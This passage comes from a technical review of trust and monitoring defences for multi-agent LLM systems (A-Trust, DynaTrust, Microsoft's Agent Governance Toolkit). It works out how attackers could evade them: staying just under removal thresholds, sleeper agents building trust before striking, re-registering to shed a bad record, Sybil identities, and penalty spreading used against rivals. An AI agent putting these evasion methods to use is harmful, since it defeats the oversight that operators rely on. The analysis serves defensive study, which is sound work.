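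The fourth column does not directly give the rate of false restrictions, because some of the "other" messages in the table have a different fault and the software should withhold them anyway. If it did, and the errors were independent, the five dimensions other than factual accuracy would together block 31% of sound messages. In later tests on conversations without an attack, the software flagged 6.7–9.6%.

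A-Trust is weakest at judging factual accuracy, because attention patterns cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. It therefore uses two thresholds for factual accuracy, accepting messages that score below the lower one and rejecting those that score above the upper one. For scores in between, it uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model connected to web search, to check the facts. This is sensible for general knowledge but less so for a company's internal affairs, because a web search cannot confirm next quarter's staff costs and the check would send the message to an outside service.

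### Results for the message filter

The main tests used small groups of agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, connected in a chain, in a tree, or all to each other. The agents answered physics questions from MMLU and yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that need several steps of reasoning, worked on math problems from MATH, and wrote short programs for MBPP.

Of the four attacks, AiTM ("agent-in-the-middle") intercepts an agent's messages and rewrites them so that the group refuses the task. AutoTransform turns an agent's profile into a malicious one, AutoInject inserts errors into an agent's messages, and NetSafe spreads misinformation. For AiTM, the attack success rate is the share of questions the group refuses to answer. For the other three, it is the share of answers that are wrong, including mistakes the group would have made without an attack.

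The filter caught 77–90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, task and arrangement of agents. Asking a model to rate the messages caught 50–68%. The results for StrategyQA with agents in a chain are fairly typical:

| Defence | No attack (wrong answers) | AiTM (refusals) | AutoTransform (wrong answers) | AutoInject (wrong answers) | NetSafe (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 90.3% | 64.4% | 62.6% | 74.6% |
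| Message filter | 36.2% | 20.8% | 42.3% | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| Filter and removal of agents | 36.2% | 1.8% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 45.3% |

Most of AutoTransform's 42.3% success rate with the filter reflects errors the group makes anyway, since it got 36.2% of answers wrong with no attacker present. The attack added about 30 percentage points of error without the filter and about 6 with it.

The filter also worked with stronger agents. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and Llama still did the scoring, the filter cut AiTM's success rate on the physics questions from 89.7% to 15.9%.

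He et al. write that the filter lowers accuracy by less than 2% when there is no attack. But their results show a loss of more than two percentage points in six of the 12 combinations of task and agent arrangement, with an average of 2.2. The largest loss was on MBPP with all agents connected, where accuracy fell from 71.3% to 67.2%.

The filter may also block a larger share of sound messages than the 6.7–9.6% that He and colleagues reported. They computed that range only from questions the group answered correctly, so it excludes cases where the filter blocked a useful message and the group then answered incorrectly.

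All four attacks put bad content into messages, which is what the six dimensions measure. But an unauthorised request can score perfectly on all six. "Please send me the names and salaries for the budget" is clear, relevant and grammatical, and none of the scores depends on whether the sender is allowed to see salaries. He and colleagues acknowledge that A-Trust may miss subtle malicious messages, but they expect such messages to do little damage. That may be true of errors in a physics problem, but it is not true of confidential data, which a single polite request can be enough to expose.

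### The removal rule

The system also keeps a record of each agent's scores and flags. He et al. tested a rule that removes an agent if the system has flagged more than 80% of the agent's messages over the last 20 queries. With one message per query, that means at least 17 flags.

The rule identified every compromised agent in all the tests and removed no agents in runs without an attack. On StrategyQA with agents in a chain, the filter alone cut AiTM's success rate from 90.3% to 20.8%, and adding the rule cut it to 1.8%.

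Detection can be perfect even though the filter misses up to 23% of malicious messages, because the system checks again after every query and will almost certainly remove a persistent attacker eventually. If the filter catches 77% and each query is independent, an agent that sends only bad messages has about a 30% chance of collecting 17 flags in a given 20 queries. The MATH test has 500 problems, or 25 separate batches of 20, and the chance of such an agent escaping in every batch is about 0.02%.

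An attacker that misbehaves only half the time is another matter. Suppose the filter catches every bad message and never flags a good one. The chance of at least 17 flags in 20 queries is then

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13%

The numbers in the first bracket count the ways of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 flags. Even with a check after each of 500 queries, the chance of removal is at most about 22%. An attacker that knows the rule can avoid removal entirely by sending 16 bad messages in every 20, because that is exactly 80% and doesn't exceed the threshold.

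This would be harmless only if the filter caught every bad message. At the measured detection rates, an agent that sends 250 bad messages over 500 queries would get roughly 24 to 57 of them through to other agents. The removal rule is supposed to stop agents that slowly get bad messages through like this, but it works worst against them.

The same arithmetic explains why the rule removed no honest agents. An honest agent with 10% of its messages flagged has practically no chance of collecting 17 flags in 20. In fact, even an agent that the filter wrongly flagged half the time would usually keep its place. The clean result therefore owes more to the lenient limit than to accurate scoring, and a lower limit would catch many more intermittent attackers at little cost. The following figures are for a single batch of 20 queries, on the same assumptions:

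| Remove the agent if flags exceed | Flags needed | Chance of removing an agent that misbehaves half the time | Chance of removing an honest agent with 10% of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 | 0.13% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 11 | 41% | Less than one in a million |
| 30% | 7 | 94% | 0.24% |

These figures make the lower limits look somewhat better than they are, because an honest agent's flags may not be independent. If an agent's job is to pass on terse error logs, the filter might mark most of its messages down for clarity or quality, and the agent could then be removed despite doing nothing wrong. An operator could check for this by running each role without an attacker before choosing a limit.

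He and colleagues discuss attackers that adapt to the system but did not test any. They argue that the agent records would expose even a short burst of malicious activity, but this is not true of a burst of 16 messages. They also consider it unrealistic for an attacker to tune messages to evade the scores, since this would require access to the system. However, the scoring model is public, and they have released their code and dataset. An attacker could train similar regressions and test messages against them without access to the system, though small differences in the context might make the results less reliable.

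### Removing an honest agent

In AiTM, the attacker rewrites an honest agent's messages in transit. The system counts removing this agent as a successful detection. Cutting off a hijacked channel is reasonable, but the group also loses a working member. He et al. also tested AiTM on MetaGPT, a framework in which agents act as the product manager, architect, project manager and engineer of a software team. The rule identified the compromised agent in every role, but removing the engineer, for example, may make it harder for the team to write software.

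Other honest agents may also be at risk of removal during an attack. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *INFA-Guard* that agents misled by an attacker continue to spread the false information even after a defence has dealt with the attacker. A-Trust could therefore flag these agents' messages as well. It removed no honest agents in runs without an attack, but that result does not cover this case.

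In the StrategyQA results, removing the attacker did not seem to restore the group to normal. The share of wrong answers stayed between 39.7% and 45.3% for the three attacks that cause errors, compared with 36.2% without an attack. The loss of one agent may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the three attacks left different error rates.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing an important agent can make the whole task fail. The paper's system, AcMAS, keeps a suspect agent in the group and adjusts its internal activations towards their normal pattern. AcMAS completed 97% of tasks, compared with 83% for defences that isolate agents. Unlike A-Trust, it needs access to the internals of every agent's model. INFA-Guard replaces the attacker with a benign agent and corrects the replies of the agents that the attacker misled.

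## DynaTrust: isolating an agent when its score collapses

A-Trust evaluates an agent on its last 20 queries, and each removal leaves the group one member short. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against sleeper agents, scores an agent on its whole history and replaces it when the score falls too low. In tests on code generation, it blocked about 92% of attacks, and the agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks as without it. But under the rule as printed in the paper, the longer an agent has behaved well, the more attacks it can make before being isolated, which favours a sleeper agent that waits before attacking.

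### From message to verdict

DynaTrust checks the instructions that agents send each other. Suppose the coder in a software team asks the tester to run a script that also uploads the project's passwords. The instruction goes through up to four steps:

1. The fast auditor, a small language model running locally, estimates the risk that the instruction is malicious. If the risk is below 0.25, the tester receives the instruction at once. Otherwise it goes to a jury.
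2. The software forms the jury from agents that have high trust scores and whose roles fit the subject. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence on the same scale. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. The software weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its confidence, and then passes or blocks the instruction.
4. The verdict changes the coder's own trust score. If the score falls below 0.3, the software cuts all the coder's message links and a replica takes over the role.

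The collective risk in the third step is the total weight of the jurors who vote to block, divided by the total weight of the jury. For example, three jurors with trust scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 and confidence of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have weights of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.48. If the first and third vote to block, the collective risk is 1.38 / 1.83, or about 0.75. Li and colleagues do not give the collective risk at which DynaTrust blocks an instruction.

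Turning each rating into a yes or no before adding them up discards useful information. If every juror rates the risk at 0.84, none votes to block and the collective risk is zero. Jurors also report their own confidence, so a malicious juror can claim 1.0 and outvote a more trusted juror who reports less. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, and that a group of malicious agents specialising in one subject could protect each other.

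### The score update

The trust score is the Beta formula, α / (α + β), with extra weight on bad behaviour:

- after a safe verdict, α increases by ω
- after an unsafe verdict, β increases by ω × Ψ

Here ω is a context weight of at least 1, which is larger for critical tasks such as writing code. Ψ is the penalty factor, which Li and colleagues say is much greater than 1, without giving an exact value. Every agent starts with a score of 1.0, so β must start at zero.

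The following figures assume a penalty factor of 10, a constant context weight of 1, and α equal to the number of safe verdicts.

| Safe verdicts on record | Score after one unsafe verdict | Unsafe verdicts needed for isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 47 |

Under these assumptions, a single malicious action can make trust collapse rapidly only if the agent has at most four safe verdicts, and a sleeper agent that has spent months earning trust has far more. Li and colleagues write that such a collapse can happen if the action is detected with high confidence, but the jury's confidence does not affect the size of the fall, because the verdict enters the update as 0 or 1. A larger context weight does not help if the agent always does the same kind of work, since it multiplies good and bad evidence alike.

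A larger penalty factor would help, but it could also isolate honest agents. The factor would have to be at least 467 to isolate an agent with 200 safe verdicts after one unsafe verdict. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks in the experiment. If an honest agent received unsafe verdicts at that rate, any factor above about 104 would eventually isolate it. With a factor of 10, an agent can receive unsafe verdicts in up to 18% of its interactions indefinitely, and its score will still settle above the threshold.

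The jury still blocks each instruction it judges unsafe, so 47 unsafe verdicts mean 47 failed attacks. The attacks it misses are the danger, because they count as safe verdicts and raise the attacker's score. The underlying problem is that old evidence never fades. With the forgetting factor of 0.9 discussed earlier, two unsafe verdicts in a row would isolate an agent, however long its clean record.

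In the DynaTrust case study, Li and colleagues tracked a coder agent's trust score through a workload of 100 turns that included 20 attacks. The score dropped at several turns, including 7 and 34, and partly recovered each time. It fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. They present this delay as tolerance of occasional errors.

The printed rule does not seem to produce this curve. If a single verdict took the score from at least 0.3 to 0.226, it must have contributed at least 32% of all the penalties in β, so the coder had received no more than three unsafe verdicts. With three, the penalty factor would have to be about 75, which would have isolated the coder at turn 7. The context weight may have changed between turns, one turn may have included several verdicts, or the software may use a different rule, perhaps one that discounts older verdicts. The paper lists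 tuned settings of α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 without explaining them. They cannot be the starting values, because they would give a score of 0.79 instead of 1.0.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent earns a good record and then turns malicious. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions while one attacker argued for a wrong answer. The system's owner graded each agent on ten warm-up questions, and the software attached the resulting trust score to its later messages. An attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly did more damage than it could have without trust scores. With agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, the attack success rate (here, the share of honest agents' answers that the attacker turned from right to wrong) rose from 9% to 95%.

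Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions reduced that figure to 15%. But for three of the five models, the attack still succeeded more often than with no trust scores and no warm-up trick. These scores determined how much the agents listened to each other, whereas DynaTrust's affect jury votes and isolation, so the size of the effect may be different there. Still, the experiment shows that a good record can help an attacker, and that how well the remedy works depends on how quickly new evidence outweighs that record.

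### Results on code generation

Li and colleagues mixed short, automatically tested programming problems from HumanEval with attack triggers from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, using five ordinary samples for each attack. They turned some of the coder agents into insiders, which worked normally until a trigger appeared and then injected malicious instructions or code. The agents ran in four frameworks on five models, giving 20 settings. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

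| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| AgentShield | 48.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These block rates exclude attacks that the underlying model refused by itself, which were another 4–10%.

Compared with isolating an agent after any failed check, DynaTrust's tolerance lets through about two more attacks in every 100 and completes 92 more ordinary tasks in every 500. Most operators would probably accept that tradeoff for code that someone reviews before use, but not if one successful attack could wipe a production database.

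The false positive rate is a proportion of tasks, not agents. Li and colleagues do not report how many honest agents DynaTrust isolated, or how long a team took to recover from a mistaken isolation. The attacks ran alongside the ordinary tasks, so the completion figures do not quite measure performance without attacks.

The results varied little between frameworks. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the five models in each framework. Li and colleagues report task completion only as an overall average.

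| Framework | Attacks blocked, average | Range across models | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 91.2% | 86.3–96.4% | 1.9% |
| AutoGen | 91.2% | 85.4–95.8% | 2.4% |
| MetaGPT | 92.9% | 88.5–96.1% | 2.7% |
| ChatDev | 93.9% | 88.2–99.0% | 2.5% |

The abstract contains two small errors. It gives the improvement over AgentShield as 41.7%, but the averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. It also states that all rates exceed 86%, although the lowest is 85.4%.

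A bigger concern is that the comparison with AgentShield may not be fair. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed *AgentShield* to keep a group of agents' answers accurate. It selects the most influential 30% of agents and audits the chain of messages leading to them. Small models check each output, and if any of them flags a problem, larger models vote. In the original tests, on general knowledge, mathematics and similar questions, AgentShield recovered 92.5% of the accuracy lost to attacks. This is different from measuring the share of attacks blocked, and a system that deliberately leaves some messages unchecked will do badly on that measure.

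Li and colleagues say AgentShield did worse because it judges every interaction in isolation. This is only partly right, because AgentShield ignores agents' recent audit results when judging whether an output is safe but uses them to choose which agents to audit.

The tests also used attackers that did not adapt to the defence. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the attack material, and the fast auditor was a compressed version of the same model. A stronger model might write instructions that the auditor rates below 0.25, and these would then never reach the jury.

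### Which parts do the work

Li and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. These are averages over the 20 settings, again calculated from the published results:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast auditor only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except score updates | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

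Updating the scores raised the share of blocked attacks by 12 percentage points and cut false flags by almost two thirds. This is the paper's best evidence that keeping a history helps. The improvement in both figures is somewhat surprising, since a stricter filter usually catches more attacks but also flags more innocent messages. Both may have improved because the scores give more weight to reliable jurors.

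The jump from 40.5% to 80.2% is harder to explain. When the jury works alone, it presumably examines every instruction, so adding an auditor that lets some instructions skip the jury should not double the number of attacks blocked. Isolation might account for the difference, but it depends on the score, which this version does not update. Li and colleagues do not explain how this version isolates agents, and they did not test the full system without replacement.

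### What a replica can fix

DynaTrust gives the replica the old agent's role and capabilities but not its memory, and connects it to the same neighbours. In the case study, the replacement coder had a score of about 0.95 over its first few turns, and it blocked a new attack at turn 89.

DynaTrust limits the harm from a mistaken isolation by replacing the isolated agent. *BlindGuard* (2025), by contrast, describes a defence that only cuts a suspect's links. If DynaTrust isolates a team's coder, the team gets a new one, but the replica lacks whatever the old coder had worked out about the task. If the old coder was halfway through tracing a bug, the replica has to start again.

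Other designs repair agents more selectively. *PropGuard* (2026) identifies which part of an agent's state, such as its memory or a tool's output, introduced the harmful content, then cleans that part and generates a new reply. AcMAS, by Xu and colleagues, corrects an agent's internal activations more strongly the further they depart from normal. Both should lose less of an honest agent's work than a full replacement would, but both depend on locating the fault correctly.

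A replica without the old memory does not help if the fault lies in the model itself. The term "sleeper agent" comes from research on models that developers had trained to misbehave on a trigger. Such training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a replica running on the same weights has the same hidden behaviour, and DynaTrust gives it a fresh score. Li and colleagues' experiment did not cover this case, because they simulated insiders on commercial models instead of training a trigger into the weights.

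INFA-Guard, by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the attacker with a copy of a benign agent, including its model, memory, role and plugins. This removes a faulty model if the benign agent runs on a different one, but not if the whole team shares weights. Copying the role might also replace a team's only coder with a second project manager.

The fault may also lie outside the model and the agent's private memory. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that recovery has to reset every place where an agent's state persists, including shared databases, startup files and plugins. In May 2026, malicious software in about 323 packages from the npm code registry installed commands in the settings of coding agents and editors, where they ran at the start of each session. A replica that loads the same settings would run them too, even if its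 memory was clean.

### Looking for the fault in the model

Several methods look for hidden triggers directly, and unlike DynaTrust, they have been tested on models with triggers in their weights. Matsuoka reports that a Microsoft scanner, which looks for traces of the training examples that created the trigger, identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models whose triggers made them write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

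Finding a trigger exactly can be difficult even in a simple case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour. An investigator could still use these phrases to learn roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

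A detector may not need to find the trigger. Matsuoka describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect almost perfectly when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. However, a classifier may not work on other models, and an attacker who knows the classifier could train a model to evade it. Specialised retraining has also weakened hidden behaviours without knowledge of the trigger, but none of these methods can guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviours.

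Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no publicly confirmed case of a hidden trigger in a released model's weights. Faults in memory and settings are therefore the more pressing problem for now, and a replica can fix some of them. Matsuoka prefers to protect systems by restricting what agents can reach. DynaTrust instead audits instructions between agents, so a coder agent with permission to delete files could delete them without sending a message for it to audit.

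### Starting with full trust

Giving every new agent a score of 1.0 makes some sense in a team that one operator has set up. The agents can work immediately, and the jury needs members with positive scores. If all the jurors had a score of zero, their votes would have no weight and the collective risk would always be zero.

The same rule is risky where outsiders can add agents, because an attacker with a ruined reputation can return under a new name with full trust and possibly a seat on the jury. In a market simulation described in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), seller agents exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being instructed to. Tests for manipulative intent detected attempts to exploit the early period, before buyers' monitoring had matured, at a rate of about 43%. Starting newcomers at the lowest trust level and making them earn permissions removes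 most of this opportunity, but it also restricts honest newcomers until they have built a record.

DynaTrust's high starting score does not protect honest newcomers for long either. With a penalty factor of 10, one unsafe verdict in an agent's first five interactions isolates it. If 2.2% of an honest agent's interactions are wrongly judged unsafe, and these errors are independent, DynaTrust isolates about one honest newcomer in ten within its first five interactions. Every replica faces the same risk, including one that has just replaced an honest agent.

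## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: privilege levels and agent identity

Unlike DynaTrust, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project released in April 2026, starts new agents in the middle of its trust scale. It also ties each agent to a cryptographic key and a responsible person. Companies can install it today, but Microsoft's documents mostly describe what the software should do and give little evidence of how well it works. They also give conflicting values for several thresholds, so a new agent may be able to change files according to one document but not another.

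Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes packages for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET that add controls to existing agent frameworks. Agent OS intercepts each action and checks it against the operator's policies, AgentMesh handles identities and trust scores, and the Agent Hypervisor limits what an agent can reach. The toolkit has since reached version 4.0.0, but its Rust package, *agentmesh 4.0.0*, is still a public preview. Most of the published settings come from draft specifications and guides to version 3, so they may differ in version 4.

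### The four rings

Processors run the core of an operating system in a privileged mode, Ring 0, and ordinary programs in a restricted one, Ring 3. The toolkit applies the same idea to agents. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), by a Microsoft employee writing as mosiddi, assigns each agent to one of four permission tiers, called rings, based on its trust score, which runs from 0 to 1000. The limits on files and tools below are the defaults in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification.

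| Ring | Score | Main permissions | Files | Tools running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Full system access, including changes to policies | All | 32 |
| 1 | 700–899 | Coordination between agents, more powerful tools | All | 16 |
| 2 | 400–699 | Standard tools within the agent's assigned scope | Its own directories and any others granted to it | 8 |
| 3 | Below 400 | Reading only, in a sandbox | No direct access | 2 |

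A Ring 3 agent also has no network access and can't start other programs, so it has to read data through its tools.

The hypervisor decides which ring an action requires. Administrative actions require Ring 0, irreversible changes Ring 1, reversible changes Ring 2, and reads Ring 3. This accounts for irreversibility but not confidentiality, which Shi and colleagues treat as equally important. Reading the salary table therefore requires only Ring 3, the least privileged ring. A separate permission can still protect the table, but the trust score adds nothing to that protection.

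Letting a score unlock Ring 0 is dangerous because an agent that can change policies can remove its own restrictions. An agent may also reach the required score quickly. In Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, an earlier Rust release, an agent starts at 500, gains 10 points for each success and loses 50 for each failure. A sleeper agent would need only 40 easy successes to reach 900. The hypervisor specification is safer on this point, since no score gives access to Ring 0 and a human engineer must approve each operation there.

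### Where a newcomer starts

According to mosiddi, new and untrusted agents start in Ring 3 and must earn access to more privileged rings. This conflicts with Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), which sets the starting score at 500, within Ring 2 by mosiddi's own thresholds.

The boundary between Rings 2 and 3 also varies. Microsoft's *Tutorial 02 — Trust and Identity*, which covers the Python version, puts it at 500 instead of 400. So does a Japanese guide to the .NET version, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*. With that boundary, a new agent's score of 500 still places it in Ring 2, but any loss moves it to Ring 3. In the .NET example, a weather agent starts at 500 and answers a question about Tokyo. A simulated penalty then lowers its score to 350, and the software refuses its next request, for the weather in Seattle.

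| Where the values apply | Ring 2 | Ring 1 | Ring 0 | Newcomer at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture post by mosiddi | From 400 | From 700 | From 900 | Ring 2 |
| Python tutorial and .NET guide | From 500 | From 700 | From 900 | Ring 2 |
| Hypervisor specification | Above 0.60 | Above 0.95, with consensus | Never by score | Ring 3, if 500 converts to 0.50 |

Microsoft's identity specification also uses a threshold of 400. An agent normally needs a trust score of 500 to count as "standard", but only 400 once it has proved its identity to a peer. Microsoft says this difference is intentional. Proof of identity is a weak reason for a lower threshold, because an agent with a poor record can prove its identity as easily as any other.

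Only the hypervisor specification fits the claim that newcomers start in Ring 3. It uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines reputation with unspecified environmental factors, and gives no formula for converting the 0–1000 score to this scale. The default minimum for joining a shared session is also 0.60, so a newcomer at 0.50 might not be able to join.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives another set of starting scores: 600 for an agent with a verified sponsor, 450 for one without a sponsor, and 200 for one that the operator discovers running unregistered. Operators can configure the thresholds, and those who want new agents in Ring 3 should set the starting score explicitly. The .NET guide suggests 300 for this purpose, which is low enough under all three rules.

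### One write request and one message

Suppose a new reporting agent with a score of 500 tries to overwrite last month's sales report. With all the components installed, its request has to pass four checks:

1. Agent OS intercepts the request and applies the operator's policies. One of mosiddi's examples requires two approvals within 30 minutes for any deletion or any write to a production system.
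2. AgentMesh checks that the agent has permission to write reports.
3. The hypervisor determines the ring that the action needs, which is Ring 2 if someone can restore the old report and Ring 1 otherwise.
4. The hypervisor compares this with the agent's own ring. By mosiddi's thresholds the newcomer is in Ring 2, so it can make a reversible change but not an irreversible one. By the hypervisor specification it is in Ring 3 and can make neither.

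To remedy the second case, the specification lets an agent with a score of at least 0.50 request five minutes of Ring 2 access. However, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the public preview denies all such requests.

An operator can also set a threshold for each kind of action. For writing data, Microsoft's calibration guide suggests 600 in regulated industries, 500 in ordinary businesses and 300 for experiments, but it gives no data to support these numbers. The new agent would fail the first threshold and pass the other two.

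These checks run in middleware, which is software between the agent and its tools. An independent overview, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, notes that the operating system does not enforce them and that Microsoft recommends running agents in separate containers. Without that isolation, an agent that can run its own code may be able to bypass the middleware and reach a file.

Messages between agents go through a handshake, and Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) gives an example. One agent tries to contact a peer and requires it to have a trust score of at least 700, the default minimum. The agent sends a random number, which the peer has 30 seconds to sign with its private key. The agent checks the signature against the public key in a central registry, then looks up the peer's score in the registry, ignoring any score the peer reports for itself. The peer's score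 is 500, so the handshake fails.

By default, then, other agents won't send messages to a newcomer until it has gained 200 points. The newcomer may still be able to message them, because the sending procedure includes only the sender's check of the recipient. This check helps keep confidential data away from untrusted agents, but it doesn't stop an untrusted agent from sending a prompt injection. To prevent that, the recipient would have to run its own handshake first. For tool calls, the software instead checks the agent making the call.

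A successful handshake stays valid for 15 minutes by default. A peer whose score drops sharply in that time can still receive messages unless the sender requests a new check or someone revokes the peer's trust.

### What raises and lowers the score

The identity specification computes the score from five components:

score = 0.25 × policy compliance + 0.25 × security + 0.20 × output quality + 0.15 × efficient use of resources + 0.15 × collaboration

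Each relevant event produces a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). The software updates the component with a moving average that weights the new signal at 10% and the old value at 90%.

In a weighted average, high scores on some components can offset serious misconduct on another. If an agent with 900 on every component starts violating policy at every opportunity, and its other components stay the same, its total drops below 700 only after 21 violations and can never fall below 675. If its security component also fell to zero, it would still have 450 points and qualify for mosiddi's Ring 2.

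The specification partly makes up for this with separate trust events, which subtract up to 100 points at once. But each positive signal adds 5 points by default, so 20 of them cancel the most severe event. The calibration guide limits gains more strictly, to 50 points a day, and requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a tier.

When a trust event lowers one agent's score, the agents it has dealt with also lose up to 30 points each, and the effect spreads to their contacts at half strength. The reasoning is that a compromised agent may have compromised others. But an honest newcomer with a score of exactly 500 drops to Ring 3 under the Python and .NET thresholds if it loses a single point.

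### Decay through inactivity

The score also falls when an agent does nothing. Trust "requires ongoing demonstration", according to mosiddi. An old record may be weak evidence about an agent whose model or instructions have since changed. How fast the score falls depends on which document the operator follows. The table shows the effect of an idle weekend, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday.

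| Decay rule | Agent at 900 | Newcomer at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity specification: 2 points an hour | 776 | 376 |
| Rust package 3.2.2: 5% an hour | 37 | 21 |
| Calibration guide: none in the first seven days | 900 | 500 |

The Rust figures are based on the assumption that the software applies the decay in every idle hour and has no minimum score. If so, an agent would drop from the highest ring to the lowest over one idle weekend.

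Even the 2-point rule heavily penalizes agents that work only occasionally. An agent that prepares a report every Monday loses about 336 points between runs and would need 68 positive signals to regain them each time. A newcomer that sits idle for just over four days falls below 300, the default level for automatically revoking its credentials. The calibration guide avoids most of these false restrictions by waiting a week before decay starts and then limiting how far a score can fall. Microsoft says this is meant to avoid locking agents out over scheduled downtime.

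### Limits on delegated permissions

A parent agent can delegate to a child only permissions that it holds itself, and can't pass on a wildcard that covers everything. The child inherits the parent's human sponsor and can't enter a higher ring than the parent's. Signatures link each step of the delegation chain to the one before, as in AgentCap.

These rules cover only children that an agent creates, not requests to existing peers, which act with their own permissions.

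The specification also puts a ceiling on the child's score to prevent "trust washing", in which an agent creates children with higher scores than its own. But this limit depends on the parent's ceiling, not its current score, and by default there is no ceiling. A parent whose score has fallen to 350 could therefore create a child with a score of 500. The limit on rings would still restrict the child, and the calibration guide's rule that a child starts with 70% of its parent's score would reduce its starting score to 245.

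### The 1% rule

According to mosiddi, the toolkit automatically restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, and lifts the restriction when the agent recovers. This resembles the error budgets engineers use for websites, which allow a service to fail a small share of requests before someone has to intervene.

Under the rule, a single violation puts an agent with fewer than 100 recorded actions over the limit, while an agent with 10,000 actions can commit 100 violations without exceeding it. The rule also counts a deleted database and a minor formatting breach as one violation each. It depends heavily on how accurately the software recognises violations. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary tasks, and a policy checker with that error rate per action would keep most busy, honest agents over the limit.

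The defaults in Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025) do not match the rule. The target for policy compliance is 100% over 24 hours, and the software only sends an alert when an agent has used up its error budget. An operator can choose to have the software slow the agent down or cut it off instead, but the preview has no automatic recovery, so someone has to restore access by hand after a cutoff.

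### Fake identities, fresh starts and false reports

A trust score is only as reliable as the identity it is attached to. Each agent in the toolkit has an identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys, and it proves its identity by signing with the private key. This prevents an agent from using another agent's good score, but one person can still create many identities because generating a new key pair takes only a moment.

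John Douceur of Microsoft Research described this problem in "The Sybil Attack" (2002). One attacker poses as many participants to gain far more influence than one participant should have. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. In the toolkit, for example, fake agents could endorse each other. Microsoft warns that these endorsements are unsigned and that a malicious endorser can make them up.

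The toolkit addresses this with a central registry and a human sponsor who is accountable for the agent. The Python tutorial limits each sponsor to ten agents. But the identity specification requires only that the sponsor's email address contain an @ sign, and recommends verifying the sponsor before an agent's score rises above the standard tier. An attacker who can register agents could invent addresses and register ten agents with each, all starting with a score of 500. If the operator checks sponsors against a staff directory, the attacker needs real employees' accounts, so the limit of ten restricts how many agents they can register.

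An agent can also discard a bad record by registering again, a problem that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001). The toolkit never allows a revoked identity to be reactivated, but the same sponsor can register a new one.

Under the calibration guide, re-registering is the faster way for an agent to recover its score. An agent with a verified sponsor that falls to 290 would need 31 days to climb back to 600 at the guide's recovery rate of 10 points a day. If it registers again, it starts at 600. The guide requires an investigation first, so the outcome depends on how careful that investigation is. The registry can list all of a sponsor's agents, which would let an operator carry the old score over to the replacement, but the specification doesn't include such a rule. Under the specification, the software also returns 500 when it can't find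 an agent's score, so losing a bad record has much the same effect as re-registering.

Of the three, false reports against rivals face the weakest defenses. Each signal names its source, but the specification does not require evidence for a complaint or give less weight to reporters with poor records. Cryptographic signatures could show who made a report but not whether it was true. The operator can at least hold a verified sponsor responsible afterwards.

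An attacker may not need to file a report, because the rule that spreads penalties can do the same damage. For example, one sponsor's ten agents could each deal with a rival agent 100 times, enough for the maximum effect, and then each commit a serious violation. Each violation could cost the rival up to 30 points, so the ten together could lower its score from 500 to 200 even though it did nothing wrong.

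### What low starting trust costs

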